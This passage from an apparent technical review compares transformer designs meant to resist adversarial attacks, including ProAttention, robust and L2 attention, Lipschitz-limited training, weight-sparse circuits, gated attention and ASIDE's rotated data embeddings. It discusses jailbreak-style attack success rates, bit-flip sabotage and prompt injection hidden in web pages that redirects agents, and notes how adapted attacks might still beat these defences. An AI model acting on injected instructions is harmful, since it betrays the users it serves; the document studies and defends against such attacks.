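At δ = 0.3, the defence cuts the success of transferred attacks by 70 points but that of direct attacks by only about 9. Most of its apparent strength therefore came from testing it with attacks made for a different model. The direct attacks used a standard search that was not adapted to exploit the reweighting, so an attack designed for this defence might succeed more often.

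The 1.8% figure calls for particular caution. With such a small δ, nearly every token is beyond the threshold, so the method behaves almost like a penalty on plain distance. On LLaMA, a similar model, that penalty reduced ordinary accuracy too much. The test also counts an attack as a failure whenever the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a chatbot that refuses or fails at most requests would score well.

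ProAttention changes only one step inside attention. The altered token's own vector still passes through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers at its position, where there is no averaging. Later feed-forward layers can also magnify any error that remains in a head's output, as in the earlier two-token example.

### Reweighting keys as well as values

An older proposal treats attention as a statistical estimate. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from a standard formula for estimating the value that belongs to a query q from known pairs of keys and values:

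h(q) = Σ vⱼ K(q − kⱼ) / Σ K(q − kⱼ), with K(u) = exp(−‖u‖² / 2σ²)

Expanding ‖q − kⱼ‖² gives ‖q‖² + ‖kⱼ‖² − 2q·kⱼ. If all keys have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every token and cancel in the division. This leaves a softmax over q·kⱼ/σ², which is ordinary attention.

The denominator estimates how densely the keys lie around the query, and a few unusual keys can distort this estimate. The robust version multiplies each token's term by a factor that is small when the token is unusual. The factors in the denominator are based on the keys, while those in the numerator are based on keys and values together. The robust version can therefore respond to an unusual key, which ProAttention ignores. Because the two sets of factors differ, the head's output is no longer a true average and may lie outside the range of the values.

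A variant that needs less computation draws several random subsets, each with 80% of the tokens, and computes attention from the subset with the median density. It discards benign tokens as well as adversarial ones.

| Attention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Same, with keywords replaced by "AAA" | Image accuracy | Image accuracy under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 74.6 | 72.2% | 41.8% |
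| Robust density estimate, best version | 32.2 | 55.0 | 73.2% | 44.5% |
| Median of random subsets | 34.7 | 52.1 | 71.9% | 43.8% |

Replacing words with a meaningless token tests resistance to corruption rather than to a clever attacker. Against a gradient attack limited to one brightness level, the gain was under three points in a model with 5.7 million weights. Hou and colleagues report a far larger gain for ProAttention (from 30.2% to 65.6%) at the same limit on a similar set of photographs, but they used a larger model and a different attack, so the two results don't show which method is better.

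The best version in the table also solves an optimisation problem in every attention layer, and Han and colleagues left it out of their speed comparison because it needs so much computation. A simpler version uses only one round of reweighting. By the operation counts of Hou and colleagues, it still takes about 18 times as much work as ordinary attention for 1,000 tokens and heads of size 64, compared with 3.5 times for three rounds of ProAttention. The median variant runs at nearly the speed of ordinary attention.

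### Attention with a finite constant

Robust averages resist unusual tokens but give no guarantee. L2 attention, the variant that Kim and colleagues proposed after proving that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, does give one. It scores each pair of tokens by distance instead of by dot product:

weight of token j at position i ∝ exp(−‖xᵢW − xⱼW‖² / √d)

where W is a single matrix that serves for both queries and keys. The head's values also pass through an extra matrix, WWᵀ/√d.

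The earlier example with tokens 0, s and −s shows the effect. With L2 attention and W = d = 1, the first output changes at a rate of

(1 + 4s² e^(−s²)) / (1 + 2e^(−s²))

| s | Rate with ordinary attention | Rate with L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The rate never exceeds about 1.65, because distant tokens lose weight exponentially while their values grow only in proportion to s.

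This works only if queries and keys share a matrix. A token's distance to itself is then zero, so a distant token can never get much weight. With separate matrices, two tokens with very different values can tie for nearest, and a tiny change can shift the weight from one to the other.

For n tokens, Kim and colleagues prove a limit that grows slightly faster than √n and does not depend on the size of the tokens. With 1,000 tokens and heads of size 64, the limit is about 74 times a product of matrix norms. This limit is finite but covers only attention, so the product over all layers can still be too large to be useful.

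The L2 version lost little accuracy on a task that predicts text one character at a time. Replacing dot products with distances made hardly any difference, and sharing the matrix raised the loss slightly. With a fixed learning rate, the best ordinary transformer had 8 layers and a loss of 1.017, and ordinary models with more than 10 layers failed to train. The L2 version reached a loss of 1.008 with 12 layers and trained stably with up to 18.

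Kim and colleagues also divided the attention output by its bound, which forces the constant of each attention layer below 1. With two layers, this raised the loss from 1.061 for ordinary attention to 1.246, but with 16 layers the loss fell to 1.029. Each layer still adds its output to the residual stream, so 16 attention layers allow growth by a factor of up to 2^16, or about 65,000, before counting the feed-forward layers. The experiments measured prediction and training stability, not resistance to attack.

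### Limiting every layer during training

Newhouse and colleagues apply limits throughout the model, including its feed-forward layers. After every training step, they reduce any weight matrix that stretches vectors by more than a chosen amount. They also remove layer normalisation, divide attention scores by d instead of √d, and scale down the non-linear function in the feed-forward layers so its slope never exceeds 1.

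Their most useful change concerns the residual stream. Instead of adding a layer's output to the stream, they take a weighted average:

new stream = (1 − 1/N) × old stream + (1/N) × layer output

where N is the number of layers. If every layer has a constant of 1, the average keeps the bound at 1 however many layers there are, whereas ordinary addition would double it each time. But attention has a constant of 1 only if its input vectors stay below a fixed size, and the team could not reach high accuracy without relaxing that condition.

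A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare had a constant below 2 and a loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a six-layer baseline that may not have been well tuned. On internet text, the compromise was much worse:

| Model with 145 million weights | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
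| Loosest limit, four times as much training text | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary design | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Only the model in the first row has a useful guarantee, and it predicts about half as many tokens correctly as the ordinary one. In principle, the later layers of such a model cannot undo the protection because the bound includes them, but including them reduces accuracy.

The looser models may still be more resistant to bit flips, because their largest activations are hundreds of times smaller than the ordinary model's, and large activations make some bit flips fatal. A limit on later layers would also restrict how far the damage from a corrupted weight can grow. Newhouse and colleagues did not test either possibility. Their attack experiment used small image classifiers without attention. Two of these classifiers scored about 45% on unaltered photographs, but the one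 with a bound of 15.2 took larger changes to fool than the one with a bound of 7,619.

### Models with very few connections

Another approach reduces the number of interactions an analyst has to follow. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which almost all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few entries of the residual stream.

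The team tested the models on 20 tasks, each requiring a simple choice in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has only nine connections. A feed-forward layer computes two numbers from the opening mark, one for whether a quotation mark is present and one for which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The parts involved have 41 connections in total, so an analyst can check every other effect they might have. This is impossible in an ordinary transformer because there are too many routes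 to check.

Another circuit shows that a readable model isn't necessarily safe. To close a list in Python, the model must output one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. One attention head estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model outputs only one.

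Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. The failure on long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability, so sparsity helped reveal the weakness but did not remove it. The cause may be partly architectural, since softmax weights sum to one and any count from a head that averages evenly therefore also depends on length.

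An attacker who has the weights could read the same circuit. Concentrating a task in a few connections may also make sabotage easier, since removing those parts severely harmed performance. Gao and colleagues did not test whether sparse models resist input attacks or bit flips better than ordinary ones.

Even weight-sparse transformers are only partly understood. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could predict when a single feed-forward weight matters. They set one weight to zero, had a language model write a rule for which positions in the text were affected, and tested the rule on new text. A rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of all positions.

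| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse models have a large advantage, and about a quarter of their most influential weights have a description that passed the test. But most non-zero weights still have no such description, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail on text an attacker has chosen.

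The main obstacle to using sparse models is the amount of computation they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, in both training and use, and do not expect sparse models to reach the level of leading models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then also changed the ordinary model's answer. A second test, on line endings, worked less well. A sparse model could serve as a partial guide to an ordinary one, but an analyst would still have to show that the two also agree under attack.

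### Gates that replace attention sinks

Gated attention makes a much smaller change. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = sigmoid(xG) × head output

where x is the vector at the current position, G is a matrix of trained weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can set its gate near zero, so it no longer needs an attention sink. In the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues described earlier, a gate removed nearly all sinks and massive activations without raising perplexity.

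The bracket circuit uses an attention sink to apply a threshold. When the depth signal is low, the circuit's second head attends to the sink and adds almost nothing. A gate could apply the threshold explicitly, which would let an analyst read off whether the head is active.

Removing massive activations should also remove one reason why flipping a few bits is enough to break a model, though perplexity on ordinary text does not test this. However, the gate makes bounds harder to prove, because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. It also leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged, so they can still amplify whatever the gate lets through.

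### Marking which text is data

None of these designs deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a chatbot reads. An ordinary transformer has no built-in boundary between the user's instructions and such text. The word "delete" has the same embedding in both, and each attention head applies the same matrices to it in either place. Developers usually put special marker tokens around each kind of text, but the markers influence other positions only through attention. The model has to infer from context who wrote what, and an attacker can supply misleading context.

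*ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data embedding is the instruction embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of entries (a, b) into (−b, a), so the two embeddings have the same length and a dot product of zero. The rotation adds no trained weights, and each token's vector carries information about its role from the first layer onward.

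An attacker cannot forge this mark by typing it, as they might a marker token, because the program that assembles the prompt rotates everything it has classed as data. In tests, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models separated instructions from data much better with this change than without it, and better than with ISE, an earlier method. The change also made prompt injections succeed less often, without special safety training and without making the models less useful.

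But the rotation only labels the data. Attention still gives data tokens positive weight, and the same feed-forward layers process rotated and unrotated vectors. Whether the model ignores a command in a rotated document depends on what it learned in training, and later layers could still treat the command as an instruction. Success on benchmarks therefore does not show how well the design would resist an attacker who optimises text for rotated embeddings. ProAttention's results on Vicuna show how large the gap between performance on benchmarks and against such an attacker can be.

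*ASIDE* covers only single exchanges, in which it is clear which text is an instruction. This is harder to decide when an agent reads a web page, writes notes about it and later acts on those notes. The agent wrote the notes, but some of their content comes from the page, so neither "instruction" nor "data" describes them exactly.
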